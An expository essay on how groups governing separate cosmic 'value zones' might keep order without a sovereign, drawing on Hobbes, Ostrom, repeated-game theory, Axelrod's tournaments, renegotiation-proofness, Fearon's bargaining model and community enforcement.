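# Polycentric governance and self-enforcing institutions without a sovereign

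## Keeping order among zones with different values and no common ruler

Some proposals for the far future would divide the resources of space among groups that disagree about what is valuable, and let each group govern its own share. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe a simple case in *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025). Suppose most people hold common-sense ethical views and want something like a very good version of ordinary human life, while a minority are total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing. The majority keeps the Milky Way and builds its utopia there, and the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy. Each group gets a future close to the best it could hope for, because the majority has little use for distant galaxies and the utilitarians give up only one galaxy.

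A *value zone* is a region of resources that one group governs according to its own values. Nobody would rule over all the zones unless the groups set up a common ruler. Political philosophers have long asked whether groups can keep the peace and honour their agreements without one, and value zones raise the same question on a very large scale.

### Why divide, and what a division needs

The case for dividing into zones rests on expecting moral disagreement to last. In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that even superintelligent advisers would lead everyone to one view, because people would start from different places and choose different ways of reflecting. They compare this to two people walking from the same spot, who are still close together after ten metres in any direction but far apart after a hundred miles if their headings differ even slightly.

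Groups that will never agree can still both gain from trade if their preferences differ. One group may want rocky planets to live on, while another wants beautiful regions left alone. Groups may also differ in how much they care about being near Earth, how long they are willing to wait, and whether they would gamble on a galaxy that aliens may already have settled.

The gains from trade shrink when both groups want as much as they can get. If each group values resources in proportion to their amount and has its own very particular idea of how best to use them, Moorhouse and MacAskill think a compromise is unlikely to do much better than each group keeping what it has. Their Milky Way example works so well partly because one party is easy to satisfy. A group with no upper limit to its wants also always has some reason to raid its neighbours, while a group content with one galaxy has little.

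Once the groups have divided up territory, they also need secure borders, since a share is worth little if a neighbour can seize it. Securing borders may be the easy part. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers the possibility that space is *defence dominant*, meaning that holding a territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it. Each star or galaxy could then be self-governing, with little risk of conquest.

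Promises look harder. The same post describes a hypothetical bargain between Earl, on Earth, and Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl will spend some of his resources on hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and Andy will spend some of his on running digital copies of Earl. From a distance, the two kinds of computing would probably look about the same, so Earl could hardly tell whether Andy was keeping the bargain.

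Unclaimed stars are a *common-pool resource*, meaning that it is hard to keep users out and what one user takes is gone for the rest. If anyone may keep what they can grab and defend, groups have a reason to race, and they may use up much of what they hope to claim by pushing their probes closer to the speed of light. How much they would waste is unknown, because it depends on how quickly a group could harvest a star's energy, which Forethought leaves open.

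Finally, the groups need to refrain from acts that harm everyone. Physicists have not ruled out false vacuum decay, an event that would destroy all particles inside a bubble expanding at the speed of light. If someone could trigger it, one reckless group could destroy every zone within the bubble's reach. A group could also create enormous suffering inside its own borders, and defence dominance makes this worse because outsiders could not get in to stop it. The groups also need to refrain from threats. In an example from Forethought's 2025 essay, Alice extracts concessions from Bob, who cares about animals, by threatening to mistreat large numbers of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not think it is obvious that a legal system able to prevent such threats would be stable, or that all the parties would agree to it.

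### Hobbes's argument for a sovereign

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that people cannot have security or binding agreements without a *sovereign*, an authority that can compel every party and that none of them can compel.

Hobbes's argument begins with equality. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of allies, so everyone can hope to take what others have and everyone has reason to fear attack. The safest course is then to strike first, even for peaceable people, because some of their neighbours enjoy conquest for its own sake and anyone who only defends will eventually be defeated. Hobbes calls this condition war even when nobody is fighting, because he defines war by the known readiness to fight.

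Hobbes argues that agreements do not help, because whoever performs first has no assurance that the other side will follow. People keep their word, he says, only when they fear the consequences of breaking it, and so "covenants, without the sword, are but words". His remedy is for everyone to hand over their power to one person or assembly, which can then frighten them all into keeping their agreements.

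Hobbes's account of kings partly shows how far this carries over to value zones. Kings have no ruler above them, and he describes them as standing like gladiators, weapons pointed and eyes fixed on one another. Yet he grants that their rivalry does not bring the misery that lone individuals would suffer, because each king protects the industry of his subjects. A group that governs a galaxy is much more like a king than a lone individual, since it can have law, science and comfort at home whatever its neighbours do. Applied to zones, Hobbes's argument therefore predicts armed suspicion, occasional wars, and bargains left unmade out of fear. This is bad, but a good deal milder than the "nasty, brutish, and short" life he describes for individuals without a ruler.

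Hobbes also comes close to his opponents in one passage, where he imagines a fool who says that breaking a promise is reasonable whenever it pays. Hobbes replies that nobody survives the state of war without allies, and that no alliance would knowingly admit a person who thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. The promise-breaker is therefore relying on other people's mistakes. Hobbes means this reply partly for cases in which the other side has already performed, and in those cases the argument requires no sovereign, only that people have reputations and need allies. It is weaker for a group that could hold its territory alone indefinitely, because such a group might not care about losing all its allies.

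### The claim that rules can enforce themselves

Hobbes's opponents hold that some rules are *self-enforcing*, meaning that each party does best to follow them if it expects the others to. According to the economist Lester Telser's *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (1980), a party abandons an agreement if and only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the present value of what it expects to gain by continuing.

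A more radical version of the claim is that even a sovereign's rule depends on self-enforcement. Joel Watson, in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, remarks that "at some level all enforcement is self-enforcement". A king cannot personally compel a whole country, so he relies on soldiers and judges, who need some reason to obey him. Often that reason is that each expects the others to obey. The political scientist Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, argued that because Hobbes's sovereign makes the law and stands above it, nobody can hold the sovereign to anything. Ostrom insisted that laws never enforce themselves, since people have to do it. But he thought a constitution could hold without a final enforcer if many officials had independent powers and each had reason to check the others.

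If this is right, a sovereign only moves the problem of self-enforcement inside the government. But this does not show that value zones could manage without one. Unlike soldiers and judges who see each other every day in the same capital, groups in different galaxies cannot quickly tell who has stopped obeying.

*Polycentric governance*, Ostrom's term for the alternative to a single ruler, means that many formally independent decision-making centres take account of one another under shared rules. No single centre has final authority over the use of force.

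Ostrom had American cities in mind. He saw an unplanned order in their many overlapping local authorities, where critics saw only chaos. But those authorities operated under courts and a constitution. In *Polycentricity*, Paul Aligica and Tarko also include an overarching set of rules in their definition of the term. Groups that govern value zones might start without such rules, and would have to agree on them and then keep them in force.

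### A game for broken promises

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled dealings between medieval merchants as a *prisoner's dilemma*, and the same game fits Earl and Andy. Each chooses to be honest or to cheat before learning the other's choice. The table gives Earl's payoff first and Andy's second.

| | Andy is honest | Andy cheats |
|---|---|---|
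| **Earl is honest** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Earl cheats** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Andy is honest, Earl gets 2 by cheating and 1 by being honest. If Andy cheats, Earl gets 0 by cheating and −1 by being honest. So cheating is better for Earl by 1 either way, and the same goes for Andy. Both cheat and get 0, although they could have had 1 each if both were honest.

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. Mutual cheating is an equilibrium because a party that switched to honesty would drop from 0 to −1. Mutual honesty is not, since either party could raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by cheating. If only one party cheats, the other would do better to cheat as well. Mutual cheating is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, although both parties would be better off if both were honest, and this is a simple form of Hobbes's problem.

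Incentives change if the parties expect to meet again. The *discount factor*, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a party gives to a payoff one round later. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 today if it comes in the next round and 0.81 if it comes a round after that. A payoff of 1 in every round from the next one on is worth δ/(1 − δ) today, which is 9. Milgrom and colleagues note that δ is close to 1 when parties trade frequently and close to 0 when they rarely do.

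Suppose Earl will deal honestly until Andy cheats, and will cheat in every round after that. If Andy cheats once, he gets 2 instead of 1 in that round, but loses all the later payoffs from honest dealing. These future gains, which a party would lose if it were caught cheating, are its *bond*. With δ = 0.9, Andy's bond is 9, far more than the 1 he would gain by cheating. With δ = 0.1, it is only about 0.11, so he cheats. The folk theorem is a general result of this kind for parties who care enough about later rounds. But if Earl can never find out what Andy's computers are running, Andy has no bond, however patient he is, because he can't be caught.

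A threat must also be one that the threatener would carry out. Earl's threat to stop being honest meets this test, because once both expect cheating, neither can do better than to cheat. But suppose Earl threatened to blow up both zones if Andy cheated. Andy would stay honest as long as he believed the threat, and neither would gain by departing alone, so this too would be an equilibrium. If Andy cheated anyway, Earl would not want to destroy himself, so the threat would be empty. A *subgame perfect* equilibrium excludes such bluffs, because it requires that no party gain by departing alone, even after any earlier departure.

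The game suits promises better than it suits vacuum decay, after which there would be no later rounds and nobody left to punish.

### Few, powerful and rarely in contact

Much of what researchers know about order without a ruler comes from studying villagers who share water or pasture and merchants who meet at fairs. Unlike these people, the groups that govern value zones may be few, vastly powerful, and rarely in contact with one another.

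It is unclear whether having few parties makes order easier to keep. The economist Douglass North argues that cooperation is easier when the parties are few, deal with each other repeatedly, and have good information about how the others have behaved. Hobbes thought that a small alliance gives no security, because when the parties are few, a slight gain in strength on one side is enough to decide a war. Both can be right, since North is talking about keeping bargains and Hobbes about surviving an attack.

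Great power threatens Hobbes's starting point, the rough equality that leaves everyone with something to fear. It could make one group immune to its neighbours' actions or let any group destroy any other. Rare contact also pushes the discount factor δ towards 0. In Forethought's example, word of Andy's cheating takes two million years to reach Earl, who keeps his side of the bargain all that time.

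All three features are assumptions, and any of them may be wrong. There might be a great many zones. The same post raises the concern of billions of galaxies, each with millions of star systems whose cultures slowly drift apart. Groups might settle most matters between them while they still live side by side in the solar system. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligence could make iron-clad contracts possible, which would solve the problem of keeping promises, though Forethought's later post expresses more doubt that such contracts could be checked and enforced over great distances.

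The division itself might never happen. AI 2040, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, ends with permanent property rights over cosmic resources. A July 2026 essay, *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, objects that some people would buy up other people's galaxies while others remained in a permanent underclass. Another essay, *on owning galaxies*, argues that the whole picture lacks imagination, and that a world with superintelligence is more likely to have no humans than to have humans who own stars.

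## Repeated dealings between two parties

### How much the future has to matter

Earl's threat to cheat forever if Andy ever cheats keeps Andy honest at δ = 0.9 but not at δ = 0.1. If Andy always stays honest, he gets 1 in every round, which is worth 1/(1 − δ) today. If he cheats now, he gets 2 immediately and 0 in every later round. Honesty is at least as good as cheating when 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/2.

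The same steps work for any prisoner's dilemma. Write T for the payoff from cheating an honest partner, R for mutual honesty and P for mutual cheating. Honesty is worth R/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth T now plus P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Andy does at least as well by being honest if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is what Andy gains by cheating once, and the bottom is how far he falls, from T to P, when Earl responds. Cooperation therefore takes more patience when the temptation is bigger and less when the breakdown is worse. The formula leaves out Earl's loss from being cheated because it describes Andy's incentives. Earl has to weigh that loss when he decides whether to deal with Andy at all. If being cheated once would destroy Earl, his threat to retaliate would not deter Andy.

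Cooperation can vanish abruptly just below the threshold. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a version of the dilemma in which the threshold is also 1/2. Cheating in every round is the only equilibrium below 1/2, but at exactly 1/2 there are many others, including honest dealing backed by Earl's kind of threat.

Slow detection has the same effect as impatience. If Earl needs k rounds to notice that Andy is cheating, Andy collects 2 in each of those rounds, and the condition for honesty becomes δᵏ ≥ 1/2. If Earl notices after ten rounds instead of one, δ must be at least 0.93.

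All of this is *bilateral punishment*, in which only the cheated party, here Earl, punishes the cheater. Andy would lose more by cheating if third parties also refused to deal with him.

### A last round that both can see coming

Suppose Earl and Andy know that they will deal exactly 100 times. In round 100 neither has any future dealings to lose, so both cheat. Since both will cheat in round 100 whatever happens before it, neither has anything to lose by cheating in round 99, so they cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. If the number of rounds is fixed and known, the only equilibrium is to cheat in every round, however many there are.

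Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* points out that the argument cannot start without a last round. The dealings need not go on forever. If there is always some chance of another round, Earl and Andy can include that chance in δ, and the same threshold applies.

The unravelling also depends on each party being quite certain what the other is like. Suppose Earl thinks there is a 1% chance that Andy is a stickler, who deals honestly until someone cheats him and then always cheats. With n rounds remaining and no discounting, Earl gets at most 2 in total if he cheats now, because both will cheat after that. If he behaves like a stickler, he has a 1% chance of getting n, and otherwise he loses at most 1, because Andy can cheat him only once. Honesty is better if 0.01n − 0.99 > 2, which holds whenever at least 300 rounds remain. In a series of 10,000 rounds, a 1% doubt is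 therefore enough to keep both parties honest for the first 9,700.

This is a simple case of a theorem by Fudenberg and Maskin, who build on work by David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson. Fudenberg and Maskin also show that varying the odd behavior that the parties suspect in each other can produce nearly every outcome that is possible when there is no last round, including many bad ones.

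### The folk theorem

The trigger argument is a case of a result that the economist James Friedman published in 1971. If the parties care enough about the future, they can support any outcome that gives each of them more, on average, than some equilibrium of a single round would. They do this by threatening to revert to that equilibrium for good. The threat is credible for the same reason as Earl's.

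The *folk theorem* extends this to harsher punishments. A party's *minimax* payoff is the lowest payoff the other party can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the running game this is 0, because a party that always cheats never gets less. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that when two parties can see each other's past moves, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each party more than its minimax payoff is the outcome of some subgame perfect equilibrium, provided δ is close enough to 1.

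In the running game this adds nothing to Friedman's result, since mutual cheating already holds both parties to 0. It matters when the parties can hurt each other more than they do by cheating. Suppose Earl and Andy can also sabotage each other. If both do, each gets −2, and a party that is sabotaged but does not sabotage back gets −1. Sabotage hurts the saboteur, so Earl needs some reason to go through with it.

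One could threaten to punish Earl if he fails to punish Andy, then to punish Andy if he fails to punish Earl for that, and so on. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, used such a series of threats for parties who do not discount the future. Fudenberg and Maskin show that it can fail when the parties do discount the future. If punishing hurts the punisher more than the offender, each punishment in the series has to last longer than the one before, and rounds in the distant future soon count for too little to deter anyone.

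Their own solution for two parties is simpler. After any cheating, both parties punish each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the agreement. If either shirks during the punishment, it starts over. In the sabotage example, one round is enough. Cheating gains Andy 1 now but loses him 3 in the next round, when he gets −2 instead of 1. Skipping the sabotage also gains a party 1, since it gets −1 instead of −2, but loses it 3 in the next round because the sabotage starts over. Neither is worthwhile if 3δ ≥ 1, so honesty now requires a δ of only 1/3. Earl carries out the punishment because it is the quickest way back to honest dealing.

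With three or more parties, there may be no way to hold all of them at once to their minimax payoffs, the lowest that the others can force on each. Fudenberg and Maskin instead have the others punish the offender and then receive a slightly better deal as a reward. This requires the parties' interests to be distinct enough that the group can reward some members without rewarding the rest. In their counterexample, three parties always receive identical payoffs. The minimax payoff is 0, but nobody can punish one party without suffering equally, and no equilibrium gives an average payoff below 1/4.

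Patient parties may still cheat, because mutual cheating in every round remains an equilibrium however high δ is. Lopsided arrangements can be equilibria too. Suppose Andy cheats in every third round while Earl stays honest throughout, on the understanding that if Earl ever objects, both will cheat from then on. Earl averages 1/3 per round and Andy 4/3. If Earl is patient, he accepts this because he would get 0 in every round after objecting. On the same terms, Andy could cheat in just under half the rounds. Rasmusen (1992) observes that over any finite stretch of play, subgame perfection rules out almost nothing. The folk theorem is therefore a good answer to the claim that order without a sovereign is impossible, but it does not establish how probable such order is.

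### Axelrod's tournaments

With so many equilibria, theory alone gives a party little advice on how to treat a partner whose strategy it does not know. Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, tried to find out by experiment. For the tournament in Axelrod (1980), *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, he invited entries mainly from experts in game theory. They submitted 14 computer programs, and he added one that moved at random. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself. Mutual cooperation paid 3 points each per round and mutual cheating 1, while a program that cheated a cooperative opponent got 5 and left the opponent with 0. (The formula above gives a threshold of 1/2 for these payoffs as well.)

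The winner was *tit-for-tat*, which Anatol Rapoport submitted and which was the shortest program entered. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It averaged 504 points a match, while unbroken cooperation would have earned 600. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for programs that never cheated first.

Axelrod published the results and held a larger tournament, which tit-for-tat also won. He reported it in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). The 62 entrants could all study what had gone wrong for the losers of the first tournament. This time the players did not know how long a match would last, so nobody could plan to cheat at the end.

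Tit-for-tat can never outscore its opponent in a match. It wins on total points because it does tolerably well against almost everyone, while more aggressive programs lower each other's scores. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, show that this result depends heavily on the scoring. (The first author is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol Rapoport, who entered tit-for-tat.) Tit-for-tat comes last in Axelrod's first tournament when programs are ranked by matches won. The researchers also split the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and had the group winners meet in a final. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these contests, while the program Axelrod had ranked second won 30%. In Axelrod's ranking, two poorly placed programs had largely determined the order of the nice programs because they did worse against some of them than against others.

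The result of the second tournament has held up rather better. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving 1980s code running again and repeated the contest 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs. An entry by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so it might have won the original tournament with other random draws. But the original field favored tit-for-tat. Many entrants had designed their programs to cooperate with it, and the programs cooperated on 75% of moves. When Knight and colleagues ran a contest among 272 strategies, many much newer, Borufsen's program was the best of the original entries, in 16th place. Most of the strategies above it were produced by machine training and did well partly by exploiting weak opponents.

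So the tournaments show that a party can do well by reciprocating when enough of the others reciprocate too, but they do not identify a single best way to behave. This is of limited use to two zones that deal only with each other, because neither can make up for a disastrous relationship by dealing with someone else, as a program can in its next match.

### Misread moves and forgiveness

In the original tournaments, every program saw exactly what its opponent had done, but tit-for-tat handles mistakes badly. Suppose Earl and Andy both play it, and in round 1 Earl mistakes Andy's honesty for cheating.

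| Round | Earl | Andy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | honest | honest, but Earl sees cheating |
| 2 | cheats | honest |
| 3 | honest | cheats |
| 4 | cheats | honest |

In round 2 Earl retaliates for cheating that never happened, while Andy copies Earl's honesty from round 1. In round 3 Andy retaliates and Earl copies Andy's honesty from round 2. They keep taking turns to cheat, and each averages 1/2 instead of 1.

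A further mistake may end the quarrel or set both parties cheating at once. If mistakes are rare and each party is equally likely to make them, then in the long run both are honest a quarter of the time, they alternate cheating half the time, and both cheat a quarter of the time. Each receives an average payoff of 1/2. Making mistakes rarer does not change this average, because quarrels then last longer as well as periods of mutual honesty.

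Tit-for-tat has a related weakness even without mistakes. As Milgrom and colleagues note, tit-for-tat on both sides is an equilibrium when δ is close enough to 1. But if Andy cheats once, Earl's retaliation sets off the same alternation, and for any δ above 1/2 Earl would do better to let it pass. His threat to retaliate is then not credible, so the equilibrium is not subgame perfect.

Forgiveness repairs much of the damage. If each party responds to cheating by staying honest one time in three, an alternating quarrel lasts about three rounds on average, because one party is due to retaliate in every round and may forgive instead. But a partner may take advantage of too much forgiveness. In the running game, an honest partner stays honest as long as the chance of forgiveness is no more than 1 − 1/(2δ), or about 44% at δ = 0.9. This limit falls to zero as δ falls to 1/2, so if a pair is only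 just patient enough to cooperate, any forgiveness would encourage cheating.

Knight and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes by flipping 1% of moves at random. Cooperation among the original entries fell from 75% to 65% of moves, and tit-for-tat lost its lead. Borufsen's program, which has a routine for breaking out of alternating retaliation, finished 10th, ahead of tit-for-tat. In the contest with newer strategies, one of the 1980 entries came 5th when 1% of moves went wrong and 3rd when 5% did. Some of these old programs had been too elaborate for a tournament without errors but did better once errors appeared.

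Forgiveness helps only if Earl can usually tell honesty from cheating. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, studied parties who cannot see each other's moves, only a public result that depends partly on those moves and partly on chance. They found that a version of the folk theorem still holds under certain conditions. The main one is that, under some ways of playing, a departure by one party changes the odds of the public results differently from a departure by another. Over enough rounds, patient parties can then work out whom to punish. But patience would not help Earl if Andy's computers looked the same from another galaxy whether or not he cheated.

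### Talking their way out of a punishment

So far the parties have carried out their threats without discussing them. Suppose instead that Andy cheats and then sends Earl a message: "We both lose if we cheat each other forever, so let's start again." Both would gain from starting again. But if Andy knew beforehand that Earl would agree, the threat would not have deterred him from cheating.

Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, and Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently raised this objection. Subgame perfection does not address it because it covers only departures by one party acting alone, and here both parties want to back out together.

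In his lecture notes, Ray (2006) gives an example with two rounds. In each round the parties get 4 each if both choose A, 3 each if both choose B and 1 each if both choose C. Mutual B and mutual C are equilibria of a single round. Mutual A is not, because a party that switches to B while the other plays A gets 5. With two rounds, the parties can plan to play A first and then B, but to play C in the second round if anyone departed from the plan in the first. A party that departs gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in the second, so with little discounting both follow the plan and each gets 4 + 3. If the parties can talk between the rounds, however, they will settle on B whatever has happened, because both prefer it to C. The threat of C is then not credible, so they cannot sustain A in the first round and each gets 3 + 3, which is 1 less than before.

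Choosing punishments that benefit the victim answers this objection. Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it never leaves the parties at a point where both would prefer some other point of the same plan. Earl's threat to cheat forever fails this test, and so does the sabotage scheme, since both parties would rather go straight back to honesty. But suppose that after cheating, Andy must do penance by staying honest for one round while Earl cheats him. In the hedonium bargain, Andy would run Earl's copies for a round while Earl made no hedonium in return. Earl gets 2 from this round, more than the 1 he would get by letting Andy off, so he has no reason to accept an apology instead.

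Andy also has reason to accept the penance. Cheating gains him 1, but in the next round he must do penance and gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. Refusing the penance also gains him 1, since he gets 0 instead of −1, but he then owes it in the following round and again loses 2. Neither leaves him better off overall if 2δ ≥ 1, so δ must be at least 1/2. This is the same threshold as for the grim threat, so in this game, allowing the players to renegotiate doesn't require them to be more patient.

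Renegotiation limits cooperation more in other games. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms that share a market and could collude to earn the full monopoly profit. Collusion survives renegotiation only when each firm gets more than a ninth of the profit if they compete by choosing quantities, or almost a third if they compete on price. In a variant of stone-paper-scissors where the winner gets 1 and both players get 0 for a tie, the players could average 1/2 each by taking turns to win, but with renegotiation they get only the 1/3 they would get without cooperation.

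Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, show that such total failures are exceptional. In almost every two-party game, sufficiently patient parties have at least one efficient weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) later found an error in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and tightened the conditions slightly. The error does not affect the penance scheme, which the arithmetic above checks directly.

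The test is also weak because, as Ray points out, any equilibrium of the single round passes it when repeated. If the parties' plan is to cheat each other in every round, it contains no better point for them to return to. Renegotiation therefore removes some of the threats that support good behaviour but still allows the worst outcome.

### Holding out for better terms

A prisoner's dilemma has one cooperative outcome, and the parties only have to stick to it, but parties to a real agreement also have to settle its terms. Earl and Andy could trade hedonium for digital copies at many rates. Each rate might be better for both than no deal, but Earl will prefer some of them and Andy others.

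Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce, but each side also has more reason to hold out for the terms it prefers, because they will matter for longer. Scholars of international relations had previously held that this expectation makes cooperation easier.

In Fearon's model, two states must choose between two deals before they can start to cooperate. One state gets x from the deal it prefers and y from the other, and its rival gets 1 − x or 1 − y. Each waits for the other to give in, and while they wait they pay costs c₁ and c₂ per year. They discount the future at a yearly rate r, so an r near 0 corresponds to a δ near 1. If both deals are enforceable and the states do not settle at once, the expected delay is

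(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

Fearon's example sets x = 1, y = 0 and both costs at 5. At a discount rate of 10%, the expected delay is one year, and the states have a 63% chance of settling within that time. At 1% the expected delay is ten years, and at 0.1% it is a hundred. The delay grows without limit as the discount rate approaches 0, because a patient state values the better deal more and gains little by giving in today rather than tomorrow.

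The delay harms the parties less than these figures suggest. In this equilibrium each side is always indifferent between waiting and conceding, so neither expects to do worse than if it had conceded on the first day. Waiting uses up the advantage of winning. Patient states wait longer largely because they mind waiting less.

Fearon acknowledges that the model's most restrictive assumption is that only two deals are possible. If the parties can choose any deal between those two, and each knows how much delay hurts the other, standard bargaining models predict immediate agreement. When each is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, theory offers no clear prediction. In some equilibria, the parties agree almost at once as delay becomes less harmful. In others, a party has to hold out to show that it is in a strong position, and the less delay hurts, the longer it must hold out to convince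 the other.

Fearon's historical cases fit the model, though he offers them as a preliminary assessment. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, the important concessions came only when the American negotiators' authority from Congress was about to expire. In June 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued against giving up the American advantage in the arms race for little in return, because the Soviet economy could not keep pace indefinitely. Both superpowers expected to face each other for a long time, and the costly standoff continued.

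Fearon argues that states bargain seriously only when they expect to be able to enforce the result, so the record of serious negotiations leaves out the deals that nobody thought worth discussing. Negotiators in such cases seem to spend most of their time arguing about terms, but this doesn't show that enforcement is the lesser problem. When the superpowers negotiated seriously over a test ban in 1963, they settled on banning atmospheric tests, which each could easily detect for itself. Agreements on missiles had to wait for reconnaissance satellites.

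Fearon's model also predicts faster agreement when the gains from cooperating will last only a short time, because there is less to win by waiting. Earl and Andy might therefore break a deadlock by signing a short treaty. But if they know when their dealings will end, cooperation unravels from the last round backward. If they instead expect to renew the treaty on the same terms, they again have a reason to hold out.

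## Reputation in a trading community

Earl can punish Andy only through their own dealings, so his threat is weak if the two rarely meet. But Andy may deal with a different person every round, and if his later partners hear that he cheated Earl, they can punish him too. This is *multilateral punishment*, in which people punish a cheater even if he did not cheat them.

### Punishment by the next partner

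Milgrom and colleagues proved that multilateral punishment can keep a community honest even if no two traders meet twice. In their model, every trader plays the prisoner's dilemma with a partner in each round, and everyone knows how everyone else has behaved. A trader who cheats an honest partner gets α, and the partner gets −β. In the running game, α is 2 and β is 1.

Their strategy, *adjusted tit-for-tat*, depends on each trader's standing. A trader is in good standing if he did what the strategy required in the last round, and everyone starts in good standing. Traders always deal honestly, except that a trader in good standing cheats a partner in bad standing. Suppose Andy cheats Earl and then meets Cora. She cheats him, and if he deals honestly with her anyway, he returns to good standing. This is the same penance Andy could do for Earl, except that he now does it for whomever he meets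 next.

Theorem 1 of their paper gives the condition under which this is a subgame perfect equilibrium:

δ ≥ max[β/(1 + β), (α − 1)/(1 + β)].

The reasoning is the same as for penance between two parties. The term (α − 1)/(1 + β) comes from the need to deter Andy from cheating, which would gain him α − 1 now and cost him 1 + β a round later. The term β/(1 + β) comes from the need to deter him from refusing his punishment, which would gain him β and cost him the same amount a round later. In the running game both terms are 1/2, so the threshold is the same as for a pair.

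The two terms can differ. If β were 3, a δ of 1/4 would be enough to deter cheating, but Andy would accept his punishment only if δ were at least 3/4. A more painful sanction deters cheating better, but offenders are less willing to submit to it.

The threshold is the same, but δ now depends on the wait until Andy's next trade with anyone, not just with Earl. Suppose Andy trades every round with δ = 0.99 but meets Earl only once in 100 rounds. A payoff at their next meeting is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the same payoff today. That is below the threshold of 1/2, so Earl alone cannot deter Andy, but the community easily can. Community enforcement doesn't help against a party that seldom trades with anyone.

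Cora has two reasons to punish a man who never harmed her. She profits from it, just as Earl would profit from Andy's penance, and if she lets him off, she breaks the rules herself and her next partner will cheat her. In a boycott, the punisher has to turn away profitable business, so her only reason to punish is the fear of losing her standing.

Cora also has to know Andy's standing, which she cannot work out from his last move alone. He may have cheated Earl because Earl was in bad standing and deserved it. To find out, she would need to know what Earl had done in the round before, and perhaps what Earl's partner had done before that. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) showed that a community can avoid this problem if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes according to a fixed rule. With such labels the community can sustain any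 mutually beneficial outcome. But somebody has to keep the labels up to date, and some medieval merchants left this to judges.

At the other extreme, Milgrom and colleagues consider traders who know only about their own past deals. The traders stand in two endless lines that move past each other, so no two meet twice and nothing a trader does can affect his later partners. The only equilibrium is therefore for everyone to cheat every time.

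### Cheating that spreads

In a finite population, cheating can come back to harm the cheater even if nobody can identify him. Pei (2023) sets out Kandori's model of this in *Lecture 16*. An even number of traders meet in random pairs each round. Each sees only what happens in his own deals and does not know who his partners are. Each deals honestly until he encounters cheating, then cheats everyone. A single act of cheating therefore spreads from partner to partner until nobody deals honestly with anyone, including the original cheater.

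Suppose there are four traders with the same payoffs as before. If Andy cheats, he gets 2 now, and he and his partner both cheat from then on. In each later round until cheating spreads, they have a one-in-three chance of meeting each other and a two-in-three chance of each cheating one of the two honest traders. In the second case, Andy gets 2 again, and after that everyone cheats. Cheating is therefore worth 2 + 4δ/(3 − δ), while honesty is worth 1/(1 − δ). Honesty is better if δ is above about 0.69, compared with 1/2 when everyone knows everyone's standing.

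But a trader who has just been cheated must also be willing to spread the cheating, and he may prefer to contain it. Suppose that a trader earns only 1.1 by cheating an honest partner, instead of the 1 he would earn by being honest, and that the partner gets −0.1. In the market of four, a trader who has just been cheated gives up 0.1 if he stays honest for one more round. But he has a two-in-three chance of meeting an honest trader and keeping him honest, and then a one-in-three chance of meeting that trader again in the next round and cheating him for 1.1. At δ = 0.9 this prospect is worth about 0.22, more than the 0.1 he gives up, so he stays honest and the threat that cheating will spread is not credible.

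Kandori avoids this problem by assuming that an honest trader loses a great deal when his partner cheats, so that staying honest is too risky once cheating has begun. Pei notes that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows. A single act of cheating, even an accidental one, also ends honest dealing for good. Milgrom and colleagues report that Kandori regarded the system as "brittle".

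Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, made this arrangement much less fragile by making the punishment milder. After each round all the traders see the same random signal, which sometimes triggers an amnesty that returns everyone to honest dealing. Suppose that in the market with small temptations this happens three times out of four. Containing the cheating is then worth only a quarter as much, about 0.055, because everyone will probably be honest in the next round anyway. That is less than the 0.1 a cheated trader gains by cheating in turn, so he now prefers to pass the cheating on. The milder threat is still just enough to deter the first act of cheating.

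If traders are patient enough, some amnesty rate always works, because one more cheater makes less difference when more traders are already cheating. The community can therefore choose a rate at which an honest trader is only just unwilling to cheat first. A trader who knows that someone else has already started cheating has less left to protect, so he cheats too.

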